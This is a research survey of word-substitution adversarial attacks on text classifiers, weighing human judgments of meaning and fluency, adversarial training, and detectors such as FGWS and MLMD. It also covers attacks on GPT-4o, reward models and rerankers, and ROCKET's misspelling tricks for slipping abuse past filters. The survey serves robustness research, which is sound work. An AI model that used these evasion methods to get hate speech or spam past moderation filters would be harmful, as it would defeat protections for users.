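Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar. To test this, Morris and colleagues collected successful examples from TextFooler, run against BERT, and from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, run against an LSTM. Ten crowdworkers judged each example. They saw the altered text beside the original, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

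TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed. They suspect TextFooler scored higher because it checks sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 38% of the examples. The share was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for the genetic attack. Many are errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

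Other crowdworkers saw a shuffled mix of original and altered film-review sentences and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They labeled 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals as altered. The 57% is close to the 61.5% that Dyrmishi and colleagues later found.

### Stricter limits and their cost

The same researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. With that limit, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, judges on average agreed that the examples kept the original meaning.

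The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches in the same way as TextFooler but applies both limits and rejects any change that adds an error LanguageTool can detect. The 0.98 limit applies to a BERT sentence encoder trained on similarity ratings. USE produces different scores, so a tester can't simply reuse 0.98 with it.

The table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers. MNLI and SNLI are both sets of sentence pairs, and the researchers did not collect ratings for either.

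| Data | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | TextFooler examples with added errors | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 61.2% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 28.3% | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 26.7% | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 20.1% | 95.1% | 14.8% |

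LanguageTool detects no added errors in TFAdjusted's examples, but only because the attack uses the same checker as a constraint. The ratings are better evidence of an improvement. Judges also found the new film-review sentences harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time.

### Which constraint costs the most

To find out where the loss came from, Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time from TFAdjusted and repeated the attack.

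| Constraints | IMDB | Yelp | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word limit accounts for most of the loss. On IMDB, removing it raised success slightly above TextFooler's 85.0%, even though the strict sentence limit still applied. On single sentences from film reviews, success recovered only to 52.9%, compared with TextFooler's 86.6%. This may be because a few badly chosen words probably change the similarity score of a long review very little, while each word in a single sentence has more influence.

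Removing a constraint shows only how much it blocks beyond what the other two already block, so the small effect of the grammar checker doesn't mean that grammatical substitutes are easy to find. LanguageTool also misses many errors, including wrong verb forms, which tend to be more common when the word limit is high.

One of TFAdjusted's successful attacks, which passed all three tests, changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The new sentence is grammatical and still negative, so BERT made a real error, but the attack only made the noun plural rather than replacing it with a synonym.

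### Fewer examples for training

Stricter limits also leave fewer examples for training. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the original training data and trained BERT for ten rounds, repeating this from five random starting points. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while TFAdjusted's had a small positive effect. Because the sets differed in both quality and size, with TextFooler's about nine times larger, it is unclear how much each factor contributed to these results.

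Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. This agrees with Alzantot and colleagues but contradicts Jin and colleagues, who reported an improvement. Robustness varied widely between starting points and between training rounds, so Morris and colleagues suggest that the earlier gain may have been a lucky result from training a single model.

### Why comparisons need the same constraints

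Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for the genetic attack. The difference could reflect a better search, looser constraints, or both. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler's similarity threshold for replacement words was 0.5, while the genetic attack's was 0.75. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both searches under the same constraints, on 1,000 film-review sentences with BERT as the victim model.

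| Constraints | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

With the constraints held constant, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often but needed many more queries. Switching the search method changed the success rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, while switching the constraints changed it by more than 80. TextFooler's advantage in the published figures therefore came from its looser constraints. Even the 3.9-point gap is uncertain, because TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences was 86.6% in the main experiment and 91.1% in this one.

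Yoo and colleagues found a similar pattern with ten search methods. When they took candidates from word vectors and set the similarity limits at 0.9, the methods succeeded on 17.0% to 21.8% of film-review sentences. With candidates from HowNet and no limit on word similarity, they succeeded on 48.8% to 82.4%.

Recent comparisons still mix the effects of the search method with those of the candidate words and limits. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, GAversary cut the accuracy of a small convolutional network on film-review sentences from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But GAversary changed 21.4% of the words and BAE 12.9%. GAversary also has no constraint on part of speech or similarity, and one of its examples reads "cascade over per screen". The paper recommends it for tests where exposing weaknesses matters more than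 keeping the text close to the original. Showing that its genetic search is better would require running both attacks with the same candidates and limits.

Two attacks can have identical success rates and produce very different texts. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that uses only the victim model's predicted label and works with few queries. It swaps random words until the label flips, then tries to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Four older attacks started in the same way, so all five succeeded on 93.6% of film-review sentences against BERT, with 100 queries allowed per text. The oldest, HLA, left 27.2% of the words changed, while LBA left 12.4%.

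When ten volunteers labelled 50 of the short film-review examples from each attack, they gave the original label 62.8% of the time for HLA and 70.4% for LBA. On full IMDB reviews, the figures were 64.4% for HLA and 90.6% for LBA. A success rate of 93.6% therefore includes many short texts whose sentiment readers could no longer identify reliably.

The pattern may differ for larger victim models. With a budget of 50 queries, LBA fooled BERT on 90.7% of film-review sentences by changing 14.0% of the words. Against a GPT-4o model, it succeeded on 71.7% and changed 19.8% of the words. A cap on the share of words changed would therefore probably reduce success more against GPT-4o.

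### The case that BERT is robust to synonyms

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues argue that most successful attacks work because they make bad substitutions, not because the classifier is weak. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on BERT classifiers for AG News and short Yelp reviews. Crowdworkers rated 100 individual swaps from each attack in context, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a trial run with word pairs, many workers agreed that changing "good" to "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added an explanation and an example.

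An average of 5 ("somewhat agree") counted as acceptable. By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's swaps passed, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. An adversarial example usually contains several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if all of them are acceptable. They estimate the share of valid examples as follows:

share of valid examples = Σ (share of examples with i swaps) × (share of acceptable swaps)^i

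A TextFooler example with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two swaps and 1.4% with three. Averaged over the number of swaps the attacks made, about 4% of TextFooler's examples and 1% of BAE's were valid.

The formula assumes that the quality of one swap is unrelated to the quality of the others in the same text. If good swaps tend to occur together, the true share is higher, and it could reach 24% for TextFooler if every text contained only good swaps or only bad ones. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is too generous, partly because readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate. They did not have people judge complete examples, which would have settled the question.

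They also found that TextFooler's limit on sentence similarity let the text drift away from the original in small steps, because the attack compared each new version with the previous one. When they kept the same thresholds but always compared with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

A third part of their case is a two-step defence. During training, they added copies of the texts with some words replaced by random neighbours. At test time, the classifier combined its predictions for eight randomly altered copies of each input. Together, the steps cut TextFooler's success on AG News from 85.0% to 3.9%.

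But the attack did not have access to the second step. The researchers applied it afterwards to examples that had fooled the classifier alone, and they do not establish how well the complete system would resist an attack. Testing defences this way is a known source of error. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, warns that such evaluations often overestimate robustness, and *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which claims of robustness do not hold under stronger attacks.

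### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A valid adversarial example proves that the classifier can misclassify natural text, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with one set of candidates and filters, found no such example. Several results suggest that the search's limitations contribute to the low success rates under strict constraints.

Word-level attacks have few good substitutes to choose from. When Hauser and colleagues required BAE's swaps to have a word similarity of at least 0.5, its success against the same classifier on AG News fell from 14.3% to 0.3%. They explain that few of the words BERT proposed were close enough in the word vectors and also kept the sentence similarity high. Chiang and Lee found an average of only 0.22 synonyms with the right sense in a list of 30 word-vector neighbours, so even a perfect filter would leave TextFooler with nothing to try for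 most words.

Attack success also depends on the search method, especially in longer texts. Under Yoo and colleagues' 0.9 limits, replacing words in a random order succeeded on 29.9% of Yelp reviews, while particle swarm optimization succeeded on 47.2%. A test that used only random order would have counted some vulnerable reviews as safe.

Strict filters also reject good examples. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. Many readers would accept this as a paraphrase, but TFAdjusted found no example for that review. Hauser and colleagues make the same objection to the limits of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, because their crowdworkers accepted some swaps with lower scores. But they checked the sentence limit against USE scores, and Morris and colleagues had set it for a different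 encoder, so the objection applies directly only to the word limit.

The share of valid examples from a loose attack is also misleading because an attack like TextFooler stops once it flips the label, even if a better example exists. In one review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", which nobody would write. For the same review, TFAdjusted found "some clever traits", which is awkward but much closer in meaning. A tester who judged only TextFooler's output would record an invalid example and miss the better one.

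The low success rates under strict limits could underestimate how often a classifier is vulnerable, though this doesn't show that natural examples are common. The rates could also overstate the number of valid examples, because inflected forms and other doubtful swaps still meet those limits.

### Examples written by people

People can choose any word they know, so their attempts are a useful check on the limits of automatically generated candidate words. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that had 93.8% accuracy on IMDB reviews (*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 2021).

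Workers could replace single words in a review but not add or delete any. A website highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed its new prediction after every round of changes. Each worker attacked four reviews, with at least 15 rounds per review. They fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could replace words freely, but on only 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

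Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of these examples and of examples from four automatic attacks on the same reviews. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and is approximate because the researchers left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating.

| Source of the examples | Success | Successes that kept their sentiment | Success with sentiment kept | Average queries |
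|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic attack (faster variant) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

The crowdworkers' successful texts were not significantly more or less natural than those of any automatic attack, and they preserved the sentiment least often, even though the workers were told to preserve it. Researchers with experience in language processing had an even lower success rate than the crowdworkers. This supports the view that valid word-for-word changes are hard to find.

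Even so, the workers fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment in more than a quarter of the reviews, using about 11 queries each, not counting the queries used to produce the highlighting. That is twice the 13.9% that TFAdjusted achieved on IMDB against BERT. The victim models differ, and keeping the sentiment is easier than keeping the full meaning, but the result suggests that automatic attacks under strict limits miss some usable examples.

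TextFooler's 92% is far higher than the 4% of Hauser and colleagues because the first measures whether examples keep their label and the second whether word swaps preserve meaning. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the phrase's meaning. Raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. On long reviews, TextFooler loses very little success if an example only has to keep its label, but it loses almost all of it if every swap has to preserve the meaning.

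Mozes and colleagues suggest that restricting attackers to single words may be unrealistic even for people, and propose letting attackers rephrase. The evidence so far is mixed. Adding two-word phrases barely changed BU-SPO's averages, and PLAT's attacks with longer phrases often succeeded but usually changed the meaning.

### Lower perplexity can mean more changes

An attack can also favour different kinds of naturalness. LBA scores each version of a text by a weighted sum of four properties: similarity to the original under USE, the reduction in words changed, grammar and perplexity. (The printed formula probably contains a misprint, because its perplexity term rises with perplexity and would reward less fluent text.) The table shows the effect of different weights when attacking BERT on film-review sentences with 100 queries per text.

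| Weight on similarity | On fewer changes | On grammar | On perplexity | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14.2% | 228 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 15.5% | 189 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 13.9% | 220 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 13.5% | 219 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 12.4% | 207 |

Putting most of the weight on grammar and perplexity gave the lowest perplexity but the most changed words. One likely reason is that the attack can make a text more predictable by keeping extra swaps that introduce common words. The weights the researchers chose, shown in the final row, gave lower perplexity and fewer changed words than equal weights, so better fluency doesn't always require more changes. But lowering perplexity from 207 to 189 would have meant changing 15.5% of words instead of 12.4%. There are no human ratings for the different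 weights, so it is unclear which version readers would prefer.

### Reporting success as a curve

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the limits the tester sets. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler at five settings against the same BERT classifiers. Whenever a setting included a sentence limit, they compared the altered text with the original.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum USE similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
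|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Depending on the row, the same Yelp classifier looks fragile or fairly robust. Plotting success against the limit shows the whole range, but these five settings do not form a clean curve because both limits vary. Between the second and third rows, the word limit gets stricter while the sentence limit gets looser. A tester can produce a clearer curve as follows:

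1. Keep the victim, the source of candidates, the search and the number of queries the same, and vary one limit at a time.
2. Run the whole attack again at each setting. Filtering the results of a loose run would undercount successes, because the attack might have found a better example if the filter had rejected its first one.
3. Ask people to check a random sample of successes at each setting, and use their verdicts to calculate the valid success rate.
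4. Plot the raw and the valid success rates on the same graph.

The table shows what the result might look like, with invented numbers.

| Minimum word similarity | Success | Share of successes that are valid | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 75% | 8% |

As the filter tightens, raw success falls steadily, but valid success rises before it falls. This is because the attack accepts bad examples at 0.5 when it could have found good ones, while the filter removes too many good ones at 0.9. A tester who used only the loosest or the strictest setting would underestimate the classifier's weakness. The peak of 13% is a lower bound on how often valid examples can fool the classifier, since a better search or source of candidates might find more.

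TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends using human evaluation to choose thresholds. The valid success rates on the curve follow that advice, and readers with a different standard can use the raw rates at other settings.

Curves also help compare attacks. If one attack does better under loose limits and another under strict ones, their curves cross, which a single number would not show. *LBA* includes a related plot, which shows the share of its examples that change no more than a given share of words. Readers can use it to apply their own cap, although rerunning the attack with that cap might find more examples.

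Attack success can instead be plotted against the number of queries. When Yoo and colleagues did this on Yelp, searches with a fixed order did better with small query budgets, and slower searches overtook them as the budget grew. Image research offers a precedent in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which uses two complementary curves as its main measures.

The labels on a similarity curve need to identify the encoder and the two texts it compares, because both affect how strict a given limit is.

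## Fluent examples in training and in detection

Attacks succeed much less often when the text they produce must be natural, and the benefit to a tester depends on how the examples are used. Developers add adversarial examples to training data to harden a classifier, and they build detectors that flag altered text. Crude examples are easier to make, so fluent ones are worth the extra effort only if they work better.

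### Training on misspellings and on word swaps

The literature survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* accepts broken text if the aim is to harden a model. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested that assumption in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a year before their survey of 378 readers. They trained DistilBERT classifiers for one round on ordinary text and four rounds on adversarial examples. The examples came from DeepWordBug, which misspells words ("pKorly executed comedy"), for some classifiers and from TextFooler ("faintly executed comedy") for others. They then attacked every classifier with TextFooler and PWWS. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

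| Data and later attack | No hardening | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

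Training on misspelled examples helped every time, but the gain was only between an eighth and just over half of that from TextFooler's examples. A misspelled example takes 0.15 seconds to make and a TextFooler example takes 0.7, so a developer could make several times as many misspelled examples in the same time. But when Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the training on misspellings from five rounds to 20, the gain never matched that from five rounds on TextFooler's examples.

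To explain the gap, they compared the classifier's vectors for each text. The misspelled texts sat close together, while TextFooler's were spread much more widely along the border between the two classes. Both attacks moved texts in similar directions, which may be why misspellings helped at all. The same team found other patterns outside language, where crude examples completely protected a detector of botnet traffic but did little or nothing for a malware detector.

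TextFooler and PWWS count as realistic in the study because they replace words with synonyms, but many of their swaps don't fit the context. The experiment compares training on misspellings with training on word swaps and tests both with word swaps, so it shows that the kind of change matters. Testing whether fluency matters would require training one classifier on swaps that fit the context and another on swaps that don't.

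### Filtering toxic examples for quality

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, came closer to making that comparison. They ran 25 attack recipes against classifiers that detect toxic comments, looking for texts that were still toxic but that the classifiers labelled harmless. One good result changed "imbecile" to "knucklehead". A bad one changed "incompetent idiots running Seattle" to "capable geeks running Seattle", which is barely insulting.

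They then filtered the results in four steps. After each step, people judged a random sample of 200 texts.

| Step | Examples left | Still toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove texts with errors found by LanguageTool | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove texts that a trained classifier rates as unnatural | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
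| Keep texts that two models both rate as toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The grammar checker made no visible difference to naturalness. With samples of 200, even the whole rise from 79.6% to 86.0% could be partly due to chance. By these estimates, about three quarters of the 137,110 texts that the last step removed were still toxic, and some of them may have been useful hard cases.

For the training test, Zhu and colleagues added either filtered examples or the same number of unfiltered ones to ordinary training data. They trained two detectors, Detoxify and one built on DistilBERT. The table also includes a version in which they added harmless texts that an attack had altered to look toxic, and balanced the two kinds.

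| Detector and added examples | Toxic adversarial texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, none | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| DistilBERT, unfiltered | 16.6% | 76.3% |
| DistilBERT, filtered | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| DistilBERT, filtered and balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| Detoxify, none | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Detoxify, unfiltered | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Detoxify, filtered | 23.3% | 23.0% |
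| Detoxify, filtered and balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Filtering lowered the miss rate by two points for one detector and raised it slightly for the other. The test texts had passed the same filter, which should have favoured the filtered training set, so this is a weak result for quality control. Filtering did reduce the harm that training on adversarial examples did to performance on ordinary comments. Unfiltered examples lowered DistilBERT's F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) from 81.4% to 79.2%, while filtered examples lowered it only to 80.4%. For Detoxify, the difference was 0.2 points.

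Balancing the labels mattered far more. A detector that sees adversarial examples only with the label "toxic" can learn to treat odd wording as a sign of toxicity, and Detoxify's false alarm rate on altered harmless texts rose from 1.6% to more than 23%. Adding harmless examples lowered the rate to 4.0%, with almost no increase in missed toxic texts.

### Crude edits in 2026

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) covers models that score texts instead of labeling them. Retrievers find passages that answer a query, rerankers rank those passages, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first or a worse answer scores higher than a better one.

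One of their attacks takes replacement words from ModernBERT, a masked language model, and may use up to 512 steps. The table shows how many steps the attack needed on average after different kinds of training.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 33.9 | 87.6 | 48.6 |
| Crude edits to letters and words | 38.5 | 115 | 71.4 |
| Token swaps chosen by gradients | 35.2 | 111 | 76.2 |
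| Paraphrases by a language model | 34.1 | 87.5 | 61.3 |
| Several methods combined, without paraphrases | 44.0 | 116 | 83.1 |

The crude edits insert, delete or swap letters, and duplicate, delete or swap words. The results read unnaturally, but training on them gave more protection against contextual word swaps than training on fluent paraphrases did. The training objectives also differ: paraphrase training pulls the two scores together, while training on the crude edits only penalizes a rise in score. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, but it is evidence against the idea that training examples must read well to be useful.

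All of these models remained vulnerable, and the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of cases when given enough steps. Tamber and colleagues deliberately allowed that many steps because smaller budgets make a model look more robust than it is. Their definition of success would also include edited passages that had become relevant to the query, so some of the late successes may not be errors.

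Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against a different kind. When the attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good passage, the untrained reranker scored the passage higher in 21.1% of cases. The share was 23.0% after training on crude edits and 0.2% after training on inserted sentences.

### Why the training results differ

The similarity between the training examples and the later attack explains most of the pattern. Training on TextFooler's examples protects against PWWS because both attacks swap words, and training on examples with inserted sentences protects against attacks that insert sentences. But similar examples don't always help, since Alzantot and colleagues gained nothing by training on examples from their own genetic attack.

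The way the researchers tested matters just as much. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a new attack on each hardened classifier, so the attack could search for weaknesses that remained after training. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed set of texts that the same 25 recipes had produced against other classifiers. Cutting the share of missed texts from 75.0% to 14.6% is therefore much easier in their test than a similar cut would be under a new attack. When Yang and colleagues retrained a classifier on examples from their phrase-replacing attack and attacked it again, the attack still succeeded on most texts.

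Differences in the number of examples can hide the effect of their quality. Morris and colleagues had nine times as many examples from TextFooler as from its stricter version, so their training test could not separate the effects of quantity and quality. When Zhu and colleagues used equal numbers of examples, the advantage of higher-quality examples nearly disappeared.

For a developer with limited time, checking labels is more useful than checking grammar, because bad examples are most likely to do harm through label errors, which teach the classifier a wrong answer. About one text in nine in the unfiltered toxic set was no longer toxic, apparently without much harm to the detectors. But readers recognized the original label in texts from BAE and CLARE hardly more often than by guessing, so training on those texts would be close to training on random labels, however fluent they were.

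### A detector based on word frequency

A detector can work without knowing which attack produced a text if altered texts share a feature, such as rare words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often words occurred in a classifier's training data. On IMDB reviews, the replacement words were typically about 12 times rarer than the originals for PWWS and about 16 times rarer for the genetic attack.

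This happens even when an attack doesn't seek out rare words. The gap was larger still when the researchers replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms. Common words have many synonyms, most of them rarer. A classifier sees these rarer synonyms less often in training, so it has less chance to learn what they mean.

The detector, FGWS, turns this around:

1. It marks every word in the text that is rarer than a set threshold.
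2. For each marked word, it collects WordNet synonyms and neighbours among word vectors, and puts in the most frequent one if that is more common than the original.
3. It runs the classifier on both versions and measures how far the confidence in the first prediction falls.
4. It flags the text if the fall exceeds a second threshold, which the researchers set so that it flags at most 10% of unaltered texts in a separate sample.

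In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier labeled it negative with 56.3% confidence. When FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", the classifier's confidence in "negative" fell by 56 points, and it labeled the text positive with 99.9% confidence.

Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with DISP, an older detector that uses one BERT model to find altered words and another to restore them. The attacks targeted a RoBERTa classifier. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector caught.

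| Attack | FGWS, full reviews | DISP, full reviews | FGWS, review sentences | DISP, review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 83.5% | 63.6% | 61.3% | 66.2% |
| Random words, most damaging synonym | 92.0% | 87.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% | 59.6% |
| Genetic attack | 81.5% | 70.4% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Unaltered texts wrongly flagged | 9.3% | 9.4% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

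FGWS does best on the attack in the second row, which the researchers also used to set its frequency threshold. Its false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If PWWS had altered 100 of 10,000 reviews, FGWS would catch about 76 of them but also flag about 920 unaltered reviews.

### A detector that hides and refills words

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, built a detector called MLMD, which uses a language model directly. It works as follows:

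1. It hides one word of the text.
2. A masked language model, RoBERTa by default, fills the gap with its three most probable words, which gives three new texts.
3. It repeats this for every word and runs the classifier on all the new texts.
4. It calculates the share of new texts that keep the label of the input, and flags the input if the share is below a threshold.

A hypothetical classifier labels the altered review "The plot is absorbing and the ending is ingenious" as negative. A language model suggests three replacements for each of the nine words, which gives 27 new texts with one word changed in each. Replacing "ingenious" with "great", "happy" or "perfect" probably returns the label to positive. If eight of the 27 texts return to positive, the score, which is the share still labelled negative, is 19 ÷ 27, or 0.70. Most unaltered texts score close to 1.

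Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for attacks on BERT.

| Attack | What it changes | MLMD, AG News | MLMD, IMDB | FGWS, AG News | FGWS, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Words | 95.9% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| TextFooler | Words | 98.3% | 94.6% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| TextBugger | Mainly characters | 95.0% | 95.5% | – | – |
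| DeepWordBug | Characters | 93.8% | 93.4% | – | – |

On both datasets, MLMD was better at catching TextFooler than DeepWordBug, although DeepWordBug's misspellings are much less likely to occur in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues explain that TextFooler selects its words carefully and moves the text only just across the classifier's decision boundary, so hiding a word easily undoes the attack. MLMD thus measures how easily a text's label changes, so it can catch attacks even when the text is fluent.

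### Whether a language-model filter helps an attack escape

An attack that rejects unlikely words is presumably harder to detect with a language model, but there is little published evidence on this. None of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested uses a language model to filter or propose words.

The results for DISP allow a rough comparison, since the original genetic attack ranks its candidates with a language model and PWWS doesn't. DISP caught the genetic attack more often on full reviews (70.4% against 66.2%) and slightly less often on sentences (57.2% against 59.6%), so the attack that uses a language model wasn't consistently harder to detect. The drop in frequency from original to replacement words was also larger for the genetic attack than for PWWS, which is odd because the genetic attack is supposed to prefer likely words.

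This is weak evidence either way. Mozes and colleagues don't mention the filter in their summary of the genetic attack, so their version may have lacked it. The two attacks also differ in their candidate replacements and search methods. A proper test would run one attack with and without a fluency limit and compare how often a detector catches each version at the same false-alarm rate.

A fluency limit should help an attack evade a detector that looks for improbable words, but it should do little against MLMD unless the attack also keeps changing words after the label flips, until removing any single word leaves the wrong label in place. Trying to evade FGWS can also weaken an attack. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much less effective because they had fewer candidates.

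All of these figures come from attacks that did not take the detector into account. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must move first, because any fixed attack produces texts with a pattern that the defender can detect statistically. An attacker who knows the detector can change that pattern. Carlini and Wagner had already broken many published detectors of adversarial images this way.

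### Does an attacker need fluent text?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and found no convincing case. A spammer, for example, doesn't start from someone else's message and can use any text that gets past the filter and delivers the advertisement. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still states the usual position, that people must not easily notice an attack.

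Chen and colleagues make the same argument for hate speech and other abuse. The person posting wants to pass the filter and be understood, usually sees only whether the message got through, and can't send thousands of trial versions. The researchers therefore rank success, preserved meaning and few queries above small changes and good writing. Their attack, ROCKET, requires no knowledge of language processing. It breaks up or misspells words ("foo lish") and adds distracting words such as "peace". The table compares it with BERT-Attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

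| What the classifier looks for | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Fake product reviews | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Spam | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Sensitive information in emails | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

ROCKET does about as well overall with a small fraction of the queries. A company that tested its filter only with fluent word swaps would miss an attack that anyone can carry out by hand. The low figures for spam are less reassuring than they look, because both attacks have to alter an existing message, while a spammer can write a new one.

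The argument for fluency is that text that gets past a filter must still convince human readers. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, reply that a fake review is useless if shoppers can see that a computer wrote it. A phishing email also has to look plausible, because standard security advice tells people to look for errors. Chen and colleagues partly agree, accepting that spam and fake news work better when they read well, and give up quality only where it conflicts with the other goals.

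Tonni and colleagues also argue that some altered texts are more suspicious than others. In one film review, an attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which a reader would probably take for a typing error. TextFooler's version of the same review began "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which has no misspelling but looks far stranger. They trained a model on people's ratings of suspicion and showed in a small experiment that an attack can use the model's scores to produce less suspicious text.

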